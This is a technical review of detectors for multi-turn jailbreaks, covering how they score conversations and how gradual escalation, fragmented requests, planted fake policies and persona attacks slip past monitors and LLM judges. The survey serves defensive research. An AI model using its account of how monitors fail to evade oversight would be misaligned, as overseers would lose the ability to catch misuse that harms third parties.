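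Other evidence suggests that a list of user messages does hold useful information. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tests a learned detector that scores a conversation at every turn, using either the current user message alone or all the user's messages so far. Using all the messages reduced the share of harmless conversations flagged at some turn from 51% to 22%, and the share of attacks missed from 6.3% to 4.2%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 82 harmless conversations, which would mean 24 fewer were flagged. A false-alarm rate of 22% is still far too high for most chatbots.

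### What generated conversations teach

Real multi-turn attacks are rare and hard to collect, so most training sets rely heavily on conversations written by software. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open guard model, generated prompts tend to be too grammatical, too explicit and too uniform, and a classifier trained on them learns these traits instead of the safety policy. CRA-Net's loss of 0.16 after rewording is a measured example, even though its input is only eight numbers per turn rather than the text, because fixed sentences also produce fixed patterns in those numbers.

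HaloGuard's developers give each generated prompt the length, tone and vocabulary of a realistic request. They also produce each harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart in the same step, so that the two differ only in intent.

Hu and colleagues' project was careful, but it still relied heavily on machine-generated data. Software written for the project produced 55% of the attacks in their test set, and some of the outside collections are also machine-made. They removed any test conversation that shared its opening or closing messages with one in the training set. This prevents copying, but conversations from the same generator can still have a similar style. About four-fifths of the harmless test conversations came from general chat collections, and they don't report a separate false-positive rate for the hard negatives. The rate for people like the party planner could therefore be much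 higher than the overall 2.8%.

The mix of attacks matters as well. Half of Hu and colleagues' 48,339 training attacks present a harmful request in a fictional, academic or professional context. The running example is closer to two rarer types, which split a goal into innocent-looking questions (4% of the attacks) or ask the model to rework its earlier answers into something harmful (0.5%).

Attacks written by people are a useful check on a classifier. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes MHJ, a collection of 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks, and says skilled attackers exploit the coherence of a conversation in ways that automated single-message attacks don't. Only 35 of the 210 attacks in DeepContext's test came from MHJ.

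### Failure on new types of attack

A random split into training and test data puts every type of attack in both parts, so it can't show how a classifier handles a type it has never seen. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) measures the difference for single messages that try to override a model's instructions. The classifier's accuracy was 100% on a random split and 75.5% when training left out three types of attack.

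Changing the source of the data has a similar effect. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) covers 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and holds out one dataset at a time. Ordinary testing overstated AUROC by 0.08 to 0.165, depending on which language model's internal activity the classifiers read. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features were shortcuts tied to particular datasets, and a separate classifier could identify the dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. If all the harmless examples come from some datasets and all the attacks from others, a classifier can get the label right just by recognising the dataset.

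How well a classifier detects an attack depends partly on how new the attack is. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), a classifier performed almost perfectly on three types of jailbreak left out of its training data. But all three involve claiming special privileges for the user, and the training data still included other attacks of that kind.

The best evidence on whole conversations comes from Mishra and colleagues, who trained CRA-Net on four of five attack types at a time and tested it on the fifth.

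| Type left out of training | AUROC, length guesser | AUROC, both guessers |
|---|---|---|
| Request split into fragments | 0.339 | 0.259 |
| Gradual pressure on the model | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gathering facts about a person | 0.418 | 0.511 |
| Unrestricted persona | 0.745 | 0.705 |
| Harmful request among long distractions | 0.636 | 0.762 |

CRA-Net recognised gradual pressure without having seen an example of it, because this kind of pressure makes refusals fall whatever the topic. It did worse than guessing on requests split into fragments. The running example belongs to the third row, where both versions did about as well as guessing. Removing information about the attack type from the memory was supposed to help with this problem, but it raised the average only from 0.628 to 0.647.

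Training on more attack types did help. The version with the length guesser averaged 0.384 over the first three rows when trained on two types and 0.586 when trained on four. CRA-Net also did well on one set of human-written attacks, so unfamiliar wording seems to be less of a problem than an unfamiliar way of building up harm. An operator can run the same test by leaving out one attack type at a time, and should expect results on next year's attacks to be closer to the worst rows of such a table than to the score from a random split.

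## Using a language model's judgement and internal signals

CRA-Net did no better than guessing on several types of attack that were missing from its training data. A large general-purpose language model has an advantage on such attacks because its general training already covers a good deal about fraud, stalking and manipulation. An operator can prompt such a model to judge the conversation. A detector can also use numbers from inside the model that is answering the user, such as the probabilities of possible next words.

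*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues that recognising misuse is a capability like any other, so stronger models should be better at it. It tested detectors on the market and found that some flagged any question in a jailbreak template, even one about a hot chocolate recipe, but often missed harmful questions asked directly. None of the detectors caught more than 80% of the harmful questions in every category.

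### Weighing a harmless and a harmful reading in TRACE

Miah and colleagues built TRACE by training a small chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B, to assess the conversation before each answer. The chatbot works in four steps:

1. It lists any of the 11 manipulation cues that appear in the conversation.
2. It makes the best case for a harmless reading of the user's intent and for a harmful one, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.
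3. It gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5.
4. It takes the action that goes with that score and writes its answer accordingly.

| Risk score | Meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless request | ALLOW |
| 2 | Sensitive but harmless request | ALLOW |
| 3 | Conversation heading towards harm | CAUTION: engage within limits |
| 4 | Disguised request for harmful help | DECLINE |
| 5 | Openly harmful request | DECLINE |

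At turn 5 of the running example, both users ask again after a refusal, so TRACE would probably record the same cue for both, but the scores for the harmless and harmful readings could still differ between them. One user says they want to return a borrowed book, which takes one meeting and doesn't explain why they need to know what the colleague does each evening. The harmless reading might get a 4 and the harmful one a 7, for a risk score of 4. The other user's surprise dinner for twenty explains the question better, so the harmless reading might get an 8 and the harmful one a 4, for a risk score of 3.

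CAUTION is useful for the planner because the model can suggest that a close friend ask the colleague to keep an evening free, which solves her problem without giving out the schedule. The same answer would do little damage if the model gave it to the user who means harm, so misjudging intent does less damage than it would if the model could only block or pass. The harmless reading still depends on the user's story, which the model can't check.

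TRACE was trained on assessments by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which annotated 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 harmless ones that approach a sensitive question step by step. TRACE therefore partly reproduces that model's judgement, including its mistakes. A second stage of reinforcement learning penalises a risk score one point too low twice as heavily as one a point too high.

Miah and colleagues ran seven automated attacks against TRACE and several alternatives using 120 harmful goals that they had kept out of training. The table gives averages.

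| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Sensitive but harmless prompts answered in full |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, adapted to several turns | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| Self-Reminder, a safety instruction in the prompt | 44.0% | 61.1% |
| STAIR, an earlier model trained to reason about safety | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE, first training stage only | 29.0% | 90.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

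TRACE also held up fairly well against the two attacks that weren't in its training data, which succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time. The same training cut the average attack success rate against a different model, Qwen3-8B, from 77.0% to 13.8%.

The harmless prompts in the last column are single messages, so the 93.3% is weak evidence about people like the party planner, who reach a sensitive question over several turns. Miah and colleagues also report that TRACE almost never finds a cue in harmless multi-turn conversations, while in attacks the share of turns with a cue rises from 4% at turn 1 to 85% by turn 7. Some of that rise may be a selection effect. Several of the automated attacks stop when they succeed, so conversations that last seven turns are disproportionately ones TRACE was already resisting.

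### Combining three judgements in THRD

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, describe a defence that needs no training, only written instructions to a language model. The model makes three judgements:

- how risky the current message is, from 1 to 5
- whether the conversation as a whole looks safe or unsafe
- whether the reply may help somebody do harm

If R is the risk of the current message, the score for the turn is

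F = R + Λ(R) × √(αH² + βP²), with Λ(R) = 1 − (R − 1)/4.

H equals a constant γ if the model judged the conversation unsafe at the previous turn, and P equals γ if the previous reply might have helped with harm. Otherwise, each is 0. The constants α and β set how much H and P count.

The formula does not make old evidence fade as turns pass, although Ma and colleagues describe the score as time-evolving. The factor Λ depends only on the current message. It is 1 when R is 1, 0.5 when R is 3 and 0 when R is 5, so the history matters most when the latest message looks innocent. This suits gradual escalation, because most of the messages look innocent.

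The formula then adds a penalty δ if the score hasn't fallen over the last three turns. Three scores of 1 in a row meet this condition, so as written the penalty also applies to a completely ordinary conversation from its third turn. Two thresholds on the final score determine whether the response is a normal answer, an answer under safety constraints, or a refusal. After one refusal, THRD refuses every later message in the conversation without assessing it.

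The next table applies the formula to the user who means harm. It uses made-up settings (γ = 2, α = β = 0.5, δ = 0.5, and thresholds of 2.5 and 4) and made-up judgements.

| Turn | R | Judgements from the previous turn | F | With penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | Normal answer |
| 2 | 1 | Conversation safe, reply harmless | 1.00 | 1.00 | Normal answer |
| 3 | 1 | Conversation safe, reply harmless | 1.00 | 1.50 | Normal answer |
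| 4 | 3 | Conversation safe, reply harmless | 3.00 | 3.50 | Constrained answer |
| 5 | 3 | Conversation unsafe, reply harmless | 3.71 | **4.21** | Refusal |
| 6 | – | – | – | – | Automatic refusal |

The party planner mentioned a restaurant at turn 2 and gifts at turn 3, so the model may well judge her conversation safe at turn 4. Her score at turn 5 is then 3.50, and she gets a constrained answer. If the model judges the conversation unsafe, the outcome depends on how it rates her message about a table for twenty. An R of 3 raises her score to 4.21 and she can't use the conversation again, while an R of 2 gives 3.56 and she can carry on, so a lot depends on a one-point difference in a single judgement by a language model on a five-point scale.

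THRD evaluates a reply only after sending it, to avoid writing replies that it then discards. Ma and colleagues argue that one partly helpful reply is rarely a complete violation, and that raising the score at the next turn is soon enough. But waiting until the next turn fails at the harm-enabling turn. If the constrained answer at turn 5 still listed the colleague's evenings, the user would have the information before the alarm at turn 6.

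Ma and colleagues tested THRD on two small models against two automated attacks, one that plans with several cooperating models (X-Teaming) and one that searches a tree of conversations (Tempest). Without a defence, 73% to 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model, the attack and the set of goals. With THRD, 0.2% to 4.0% succeeded. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by 2.8 percentage points on both models, to 12.4% and 18.8%, mostly because innocent requests contained alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process.

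Permanent refusal probably explains part of the low success rates, since an attacker who triggers it can't try again in the same conversation. The results don't show how it affects harmless users, because the test of harmless prompts uses single messages and so has no later turns to refuse. Tempest is also a weak test of whether a defence needs to remember earlier turns, since two older defences that judge each turn alone kept its success rate below 7%. Between 17% and 86% of X-Teaming attacks got past those same defences.

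### Self-assessment after each reply

A separate judge has to process the whole conversation again. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Anthropic avoids this by having Claude rate its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
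- what kind of harm it involves
- how urgently a person should review it
- whether Claude refused
- in one sentence, what led to this assessment

The assessment takes little extra computation because a language model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed in a key-value cache. When Claude finishes a reply, the cache already covers the whole conversation, so the system processes only the instruction and the few tokens of the assessment. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, this adds less than 2% to the computation in live use. The user doesn't see the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the conversation.

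Claude learned the format from examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had access to the full safety rules. Reinforcement learning then rewarded assessments that matched the stronger model's labels and priority scores.

On Claude Fable 5, with the false-positive rate set at 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had marked as possible misuse, and 94% of those rated high-priority. 凤凰网 also reports results for four model sizes at the same false-positive rate, with recall rising from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. An operator using this method with a small open model is therefore likely to get much weaker results.

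Self-assessment worked well on unfamiliar types of harm, where CRA-Net failed. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the assessment training, recall on those types barely fell, staying between 80% and just over 90% for fraud. Claude's general training had certainly included fraud, so these types were new only to the assessment task.

Self-assessment did much less well as a live block, cutting attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could tell from a block which message had triggered it. Anthropic runs it in the background instead, groups the flags by organisation every night, and passes accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to its safety team. One such review found more than 100,000 serious child-abuse violations by a single business customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited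 Children. Another exposed a group using Claude Code to automate romance scams.

Grouping by account can also reveal a user who spreads a goal over several conversations, which a detector that restarts with each conversation would miss. In the running example, though, a nightly review comes too late to protect the colleague and could only stop the user from doing the same again.

### What agreement with a stronger classifier can show

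The 78% and 94% figures measure agreement with another model, not the share of all harmful conversations that self-assessment catches. They are good evidence that a check that uses little compute can reproduce most of the decisions of one that uses much more.

Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful, and the stronger classifier correctly flags 700 of them. Self-assessment catches 78% of those, or 546. Its real recall could be anywhere from 55%, if it catches none of the other 300, to 85%, if it catches all of them. The published figures would fit either case, because the evaluation counts any correct alarms among those 300 as false positives.

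Self-assessment learned from a stronger Claude model and, according to 凤凰网, can't recognise harm that its teacher fails to recognise. If the reference classifier has similar gaps, the two models will agree on conversations that both get wrong. Human reviewers could estimate how often this happens by labelling a random sample of conversations, including ones that neither model flagged.

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so it adds to Anthropic's existing checks. But the headline figures cover misuse in general. Many of the flagged conversations may contain an openly harmful message, so recall for gradual escalation could be considerably lower.

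### Emotional escalation without an attacker

A conversation can also get worse when nobody is trying to misuse the chatbot. A user in distress may say something bleak, the model may agree warmly, and each may encourage the other to go a little further. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) discusses a lawsuit over the death by suicide of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot. In a romantic role-play, the chatbot responded affectionately, and with no sign of concern, to a veiled reference to dying. The paper also describes a test in which a researcher posing as a 13-year-old asked Snapchat's chatbot about a secret trip to meet a 31-year-old man and got practical advice. Neither reply contained the abusive language that toxicity filters look for.

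The GAUGE detector measures the emotional direction of the model's replies. Each time a language model adds a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. GAUGE reads off the model's probabilities for the words in a published emotion lexicon, including words the model doesn't use. It then averages the logarithm of each word's probability over the reply, which gives a list of numbers z with one entry per lexicon word.

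To learn which emotional patterns are harmful, GAUGE goes through dialogues with safety labels and updates a list of weights λ after each one:

λ ← (1 − b)λ + a × S × ẑ

Here ẑ is z scaled to length 1, S is +1 for a harmful dialogue and −1 for a safe one, and the constants a and b control how fast the weights change. GAUGE then keeps the weights fixed and gives each new reply two scores. Negative Risk Shift is the cosine between λ and z. Absolute Risk Potential is a weighted average of how far each word's value lies above or below its norm. This second score is meant to catch conversations that stay bleak without getting worse.

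For example, suppose the lexicon contained only "hopeless" and "calm", with weights of 0.71 and −0.71. If a reply has average log-probabilities of −5 for "hopeless" and −8 for "calm", the cosine is 0.22, and swapping the two values makes it −0.22.

Park and colleagues tested GAUGE with Llama 3.1 8B on DiaSafety, a set of dialogues in which the risk mostly depends on context. The best version gave a real but weak signal, with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.50 for a safety instruction in the prompt. GAUGE's F1 of 0.64 is less informative, because a detector could get about the same F1 on this set by flagging everything. HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, reached 0.63 while ranking the dialogues hardly better than chance.

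GAUGE let through 6% of 299 requests that a chatbot shouldn't fulfil for a child, while Llama Guard 3 let through 97%. The test included only requests that should be refused, so it doesn't measure how many harmless requests from children GAUGE would block at the same threshold.

GAUGE's score also doesn't reliably distinguish comfort from harm. A sentence such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" can raise the score even when a good counsellor would say the same thing. The lexicon misses slang and emojis, which young users use heavily. Although the earlier conversation affects the probabilities, GAUGE scores each reply separately and doesn't track whether the scores are rising. An operator could feed the scores into CUSUM to look for a sustained rise, but nobody has shown that this works.

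### Gradients over several turns

A gradient describes how each of a model's parameters would have to change to make a given output more likely. The detector GradSafe adds "Sure", the beginning of a compliant reply, after the user's message and calculates the gradient for a small set of parameters linked to safety. Harmful requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so GradSafe scores a message by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the average gradient for known harmful requests. GradSafe needs access to the model's parameters, so it cannot be used with commercial models that an operator can reach only over the internet.

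*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* uses a sliding window to extend this to conversations. At every turn, the detector scores the latest W user messages together, and it keeps the highest score. With W = 3, the window at turn 5 of the running example covers the question about habits, the question about the colleague's evenings and the message about the borrowed book. The detector does not use the model's replies.

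The results depended heavily on the harmless conversations in the test. With W = 3, the detector separated the human-written attacks in MHJ from 183 machine-written harmless conversations with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC fell to 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, matched to the attacks by length. An operator who tuned the threshold to flag 9% of the machine-written conversations would have flagged 91% of the real ones, though a few of these alarms were arguably correct because some of the WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates or safety tests.

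The next table gives AUROC for different windows, each measured against the WildChat conversations. Crescendo is an automated attack that moves from innocuous questions to a harmful goal in small steps. The Crescendo column covers the 149 attempts that succeeded.

| User messages in the window | Llama 3.1 8B, human attacks | Llama 3.1 8B, Crescendo | Qwen2.5-7B, human attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
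| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, more context made the detector worse. The proposed explanation is that each harmless message in the window dilutes the signal by pulling the gradient away from the harmful direction. On Qwen, the detector did best with the full history, though barely better than guessing, so dilution can't fully explain the effect of context.

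The detector failed in the Crescendo column, which matters most for gradual escalation. Successful attacks typically scored lower than ordinary chats. Their user messages were calm and formal, and the harmful content appeared in the model's replies. The questions in the running example are also calm and formal, so this detector would probably miss them too.

Husieva and Alvarez found that context can still help, but joining the messages and taking a single gradient seems a poor way to use the history. Three attempts to repair the method, such as subtracting the effect of the context, all made it worse.

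### Cost and consistency

A separate judge about as capable as the chatbot can double the cost of running the service (*ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026*, 2026). Anthropic's first set of separate classifiers added 23% to the computation (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). The newer version adds about 1%, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*. It needs less computation because a probe, a small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activity, sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger judge.

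| Method | Extra work | When the result is ready |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE | About 250 tokens per turn in ordinary conversations, 520 in attacks | Before the answer |
| THRD | Two model judgements per turn, sometimes three | Before the answer, except the reply evaluation |
| Self-assessment | Less than 2% more computation | After the answer |
| GAUGE | 2–3% more running time | Once the model has written the reply |
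| Gradient detector | One gradient calculation per user message | Before the answer |

TRACE's tokens also delay the answer, which begins only after the assessment. However, TRACE uses the fewest tokens on ordinary conversations, which make up the large majority of traffic. STAIR uses about 590 tokens on these conversations.

The same instructions can also produce very different behaviour in different models. Ma and colleagues tested SAGE, an older prompt-based defence, against X-Teaming. With Qwen2.5-7B, 86% of the attacks on one set of goals succeeded and the model refused 61% of harmless prompts. With Llama 3 8B, only 18% of the attacks succeeded, but the model refused nearly every harmless prompt. Changing the model behind a judge therefore in effect creates a new detector. Even with the same model, a judge that samples its answers may score a conversation differently on a second run,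 and the THRD example shows how much one point can matter. Rerunning a fixed set of conversations, several times each and after every update, would reveal both problems.

### When the conversation sways the judge

A language model used as a judge may be persuaded by the conversation it reads, because the user wrote the text partly to persuade a language model. Self-assessment is the most vulnerable, because a model that the user has just persuaded to help must then judge whether it should have helped. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a circular dependency. A small separate moderation model understands less of the conversation, but it hasn't already gone along with a persona for several turns.

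A model may be better at judging a conversation than at responding to it safely. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models recognise harmful content more reliably when they evaluate a text than when they write one. An operator can measure how well this advantage holds when a model assesses its own conversation, because each assessment records whether the model refused. If recall is high when the model refused and low when it complied, the conversation is probably swaying the model's judgement in the cases where an alarm matters most.

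A separate judge doesn't remove the risk entirely, because it also reads any invented policy that a user plants in the conversation. Miah and colleagues add that users may try to extract or manipulate TRACE's written assessment. Operators can reduce the risk by clearly marking the transcript as material to assess and by keeping real permissions outside it. For authorised security testing, for example, Anthropic has an administrator list the permitted targets in the assessment instruction, where the user can't edit them. O'Shei recommends combining self-assessment with controls that no conversation can change.

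## Comparing rules with learned classifiers

To compare rules with learned classifiers fairly, an evaluator has to run both on the same parts of the same conversations and set both to the same false-positive rate. Otherwise, a difference in results may come mostly from the test setup rather than from how the detectors reach their decisions.

Li and colleagues met the first of these conditions. They ran four open guard models and SpecGuard, their system of ten written rules, on the same 10,075 conversations. The table compares SpecGuard with the guard model that had the highest F1 on each test set.

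| Test set | Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | SpecGuard | 98.4% | 2.8% | 0.981 |
| | GuardReasoner | 62.7% | 3.0% | 0.759 |
| SafeDialBench, English | SpecGuard | 96.9% | 10.7% | 0.942 |
| | WildGuard | 48.8% | 0.9% | 0.652 |
| SafeMTData | SpecGuard | 90.7% | 3.6% | 0.939 |
| | GuardReasoner | 58.3% | 6.5% | 0.717 |

The guard models classified each turn separately, and a conversation counted as flagged if they flagged any turn. SpecGuard carries information from one turn to the next, so the test compares systems with and without memory as well as rules with learned classifiers.

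On their own, SpecGuard's four single-turn rules account for 72% to 97% of its lead over the best guard model, so its memory is probably not the main reason for that lead. The estimate is rough because one of the four rules can draw on earlier turns.

The guard models also ran at their default thresholds. This matters most on the English set, where WildGuard flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless conversations and SpecGuard flagged almost 11%. A more sensitive setting would have raised WildGuard's recall. ShieldGemma, another of the four guard models, had an F1 of only 0.173 on that set but an AUROC of 0.901, fairly close to SpecGuard's 0.943. SpecGuard's rules give only a yes or no, so to compute its AUROC, Li and colleagues scored each conversation by how nearly it completed any one rule. On the other two sets, SpecGuard caught far more harmful conversations than GuardReasoner with slightly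 fewer false alarms, so the thresholds don't explain those results.

The AUROC figures for two models on SafeMTData look wrong. WildGuard flagged 53.9% of the attacks and 2.2% of the harmless conversations. If it flagged conversations by applying a threshold to its scores, every flagged attack scored higher than every unflagged harmless conversation, and its AUROC should be at least 0.539 × 0.978, or 0.527. The published figure is 0.444. GuardReasoner's figure has the same problem, so recall and false-positive rates are a better guide for these two models.

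Some of the remaining gap may come from different definitions of harm. SpecGuard counts harmful arguments, false claims and degrading material as evidence, and a guard model trained on a narrower policy might allow some of these. The test also leaves out guard models that read the whole conversation, which are the strongest learned alternative.

### SafeDream and its copied results

SafeDream is a learned detector with a memory, so comparing it with SpecGuard comes closer to a test of rules against learning. Yan and colleagues designed it to raise the alarm before the chatbot gives its first harmful reply. At each turn, before the reply, it works in four steps:

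1. It runs the conversation through Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, and records 3,584 numbers from one of the model's internal layers.
2. It condenses them to 69 numbers. Five measure the activity along directions that earlier research linked to refusal, and training determines the other 64.
3. A small network turns these into a risk score, and CUSUM adds up the scores over the conversation.
4. If the total is close to the alarm threshold but still below it, a second small network predicts how the 69 numbers would change over the next three turns. It does this eight times with user messages taken from attacks and eight times with harmless ones. SafeDream raises the alarm if the attack messages lead to a much higher total.

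The fourth step measures how easily an attacker could push the conversation towards harm from its current state. The imagined messages come from other people's conversations, so the step doesn't measure what this user wants. At turn 4 of the running example, the user who means harm and the party planner would probably get nearly the same result.

Across three benchmarks, SafeDream raised its alarm an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the first harmful reply, while five guardrails that judge each turn alone raised theirs an average of 0.07 to 0.89 turns after it.

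Li and colleagues compare SpecGuard with SafeDream using SafeDream results copied from Yan and colleagues' paper. SpecGuard has a higher F1 on both SafeDialBench (0.962 against 0.901) and SafeMTData (0.939 against 0.904). Li and colleagues present these figures as context rather than as a controlled test, and the false-positive rates show why the comparison needs that caveat. WildGuard and GuardReasoner appear in both papers, so they can be used as a common reference.

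| False-positive rate | SafeDialBench, Li and colleagues | SafeDialBench, Yan and colleagues | SafeMTData, Li and colleagues | SafeMTData, Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1.1% | 17.7% | 2.2% | 19.4% |
| GuardReasoner | 2.4% | 13.7% | 6.5% | 13.9% |
| SpecGuard | 6.7% | – | 3.6% | – |
| SafeDream | – | 6.6% | – | 8.0% |

WildGuard raised false alarms about 16 times as often in Yan and colleagues' version of SafeDialBench as in SpecGuard's test. This is probably because Yan and colleagues built harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks, which makes the two harder to tell apart, although different settings could also contribute. SafeDream's false alarm rate of 6.6% is less than half of WildGuard's on the same conversations, while SpecGuard's rate of 6.7% is about six times WildGuard's in SpecGuard's test. The copied comparison therefore probably makes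 SpecGuard look better than it would in a shared test.

Another difference favours SafeDream. Yan and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, training on four-fifths of the data and testing on the rest, five times over. SafeDream's training and test conversations therefore probably came from the same collections, whereas Li and colleagues developed SpecGuard's patterns on other data. It is unclear which detector would perform better under equal conditions.

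### Why two rule systems disagree on SafeMTData

Corll's pattern filter caught none of the attacks in SafeMTData, and SpecGuard caught 90.7%. Both apply hand-written conditions, yet the gap between them is wider than the gap between SpecGuard and any guard model in the table.

Corll's filter searches the messages from users and tools, while each of SpecGuard's rules requires evidence from the chatbot's reply. In SafeMTData, the user's messages are deliberately worded to sound harmless, which leaves much of the evidence in the replies.

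Corll's patterns describe attempts to manipulate a model, such as a claim that an administrator has approved the request, while SpecGuard's word lists cover a dozen areas of harmful subject matter, including violence, financial crime and privacy. Polite factual questions about a dangerous subject match none of Corll's patterns but could match several entries in SpecGuard's lists.

Li and colleagues refined their patterns partly on multi-turn attacks, while Corll's test attacks came mostly from single-message jailbreak prompts.

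The labels also make SpecGuard's result easier to achieve. All 1,680 attacks in SafeMTData count as harmful from start to finish, so an alarm anywhere in them counts as correct, even on a harmless reply about a dangerous subject. The test's evidence on whether the same rules would also stop a student or a journalist comes from 1,154 harmless conversations, and Li and colleagues don't say where these came from. Yan and colleagues describe SafeMTData as about 1,700 attack conversations, so the harmless ones were probably added to it. If they are mostly about everyday subjects, the 3.6% false-positive rate underestimates how often the rules would stop users with sensitive but legitimate questions.

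The recall figure doesn't depend on the harmless conversations. It shows that written rules can find gradual attacks if they cover the replies and test for harmful content as well as suspicious phrasing.

### When more history makes a detector worse

If the guard models in Li and colleagues' test lost only because they lacked memory, giving them the conversation history would fix the problem. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) tested this in *Conf-Guard* by running the smallest version of Llama Guard 3, which has 1 billion parameters, with and without the earlier turns. They set the threshold each time so that the model stopped 5% of harmless conversations. This fixed false-positive rate makes the results easier to compare than F1 scores at default thresholds.

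In four of their six datasets, one language model played the attacker and another played the chatbot. The other two pair human-written attack prompts from MHJ with replies from a Gemini model, and use real WildChat conversations as harmless examples. Each source has a version with an ordinary chatbot and one with a chatbot instructed to be more compliant. An attack counts as missed if the user sees a harmful reply before the alarm or, when Llama Guard judges only user messages, if Llama Guard lets the first malicious message through.

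| Attacks | Chatbot | Missed when judging replies, without → with history | Missed when judging user messages, without → with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Ordinary | 40.7% → 37.2% | 79.1% → 76.7% |
| Human-written | Compliant | 68.5% → 69.7% | 79.8% → 76.4% |
| Generated by Gemini | Ordinary | 22.6% → 60.6% | 63.5% → 86.1% |
| Generated by Gemini | Compliant | 47.6% → 73.1% | 59.1% → 86.5% |
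| Generated by GPT | Ordinary | 22.1% → 42.8% | 66.3% → 86.5% |
| Generated by GPT | Compliant | 28.4% → 59.1% | 70.2% → 85.6% |

Llama Guard missed more attacks with the conversation history than without it in nine of the twelve comparisons. When it judged replies to the generated attacks, adding the history raised the share it missed by 21 to 38 percentage points. The history made hardly any difference on the human-written attacks. Judging by the percentages, each of those test sets probably had fewer than 90 attacks, so the changes amount to one to three conversations.

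Llama Guard may score a harmful reply as less serious when it appears in a long, polite conversation. Including the conversation history could also raise the scores of some harmless conversations, which would require a higher threshold. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, and a larger model might make better use of the same text.

The test also suits detectors without memory, because the harmful replies are often recognisable on their own. WildGuard judged each reply without history and missed only 4% to 24% of the generated attacks. But in the running example, the harm-enabling reply looks innocent without the earlier turns. An operator who expects such attacks needs a detector that was built or trained to use some form of memory. SpecGuard carries forward a few specific facts, and SafeDream carries forward a running total, instead of simply adding earlier messages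 to the input.

### Tests that a turn counter can pass

Mishra and colleagues ran several detectors on CoSafe, where the number of turns alone separates the three-turn attacks from the one-turn conversations. Such a flaw can badly distort a comparison. Their fixed formula had an AUROC of 0.9999, while GPT-4o-mini, which read the full transcripts, had only 0.659.

GPT-4o-mini may well have done the better job. With a threshold set to catch 90% of the gradual attacks, it flagged 91% of the one-turn conversations. Many one-turn conversations are direct attacks, so a judge that flags them has correctly identified danger, even though each flag is an error under the labels.

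Mishra and colleagues then replaced the one-turn conversations with 132 harmless ones from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, each with three user turns. The formula's AUROC fell from 0.9999 to 0.083. In a separate check, the threshold that had worked on CoSafe flagged all 120 ordinary conversations they tried.

Length is also a concern in DeepContext's test, where the attacks were longer than the harmless conversations. It is less of a concern for SpecGuard, because Li and colleagues report F1 separately for conversations of three or four turns and for longer ones, and the two scores differ by at most 0.023 on any test set. Length could still affect the scores within each group, but turn counting alone is unlikely to explain scores this high.

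An evaluator can check for such shortcuts by scoring each conversation on its number of turns alone, and on its opening message alone. If either simple detector does well, the benchmark can't show that a more complicated one responds to escalation itself.

### Attacks from a different source

Mishra and colleagues also tested whether CRA-Net, their small learned network, could detect attacks unlike the generated ones in its training data. They paired the 750 gradual attacks from CoSafe, which they describe as human-written, with 222 ordinary ShareGPT conversations. Every conversation in the test had three user turns.

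| Detector | What it reads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | Three signals | 0.063 |
| Highest drift | One signal | 0.616 |
| Simple network | Highest value of each of eight inputs | 0.491 |
| CRA-Net, length guesser | Eight inputs at every turn | 0.919 |
| CRA-Net, both guessers | Eight inputs at every turn | 0.929 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Whole transcript | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard | Whole transcript | 0.997 |

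The fixed formula got the order almost exactly backwards. Mishra and colleagues attributed the similar result of 0.083 to drift, since people change the subject in ordinary chats. But drift alone scored 0.616 here, so the disclosure signal is a more likely cause. Everyday conversations can be full of names and places.

CRA-Net has five inputs that the formula lacks, so the gap between 0.063 and 0.919 overstates the benefit of learning. The simple network had the same eight inputs as CRA-Net but discarded their timing, and it did no better than guessing, so the order of turns mattered here too.

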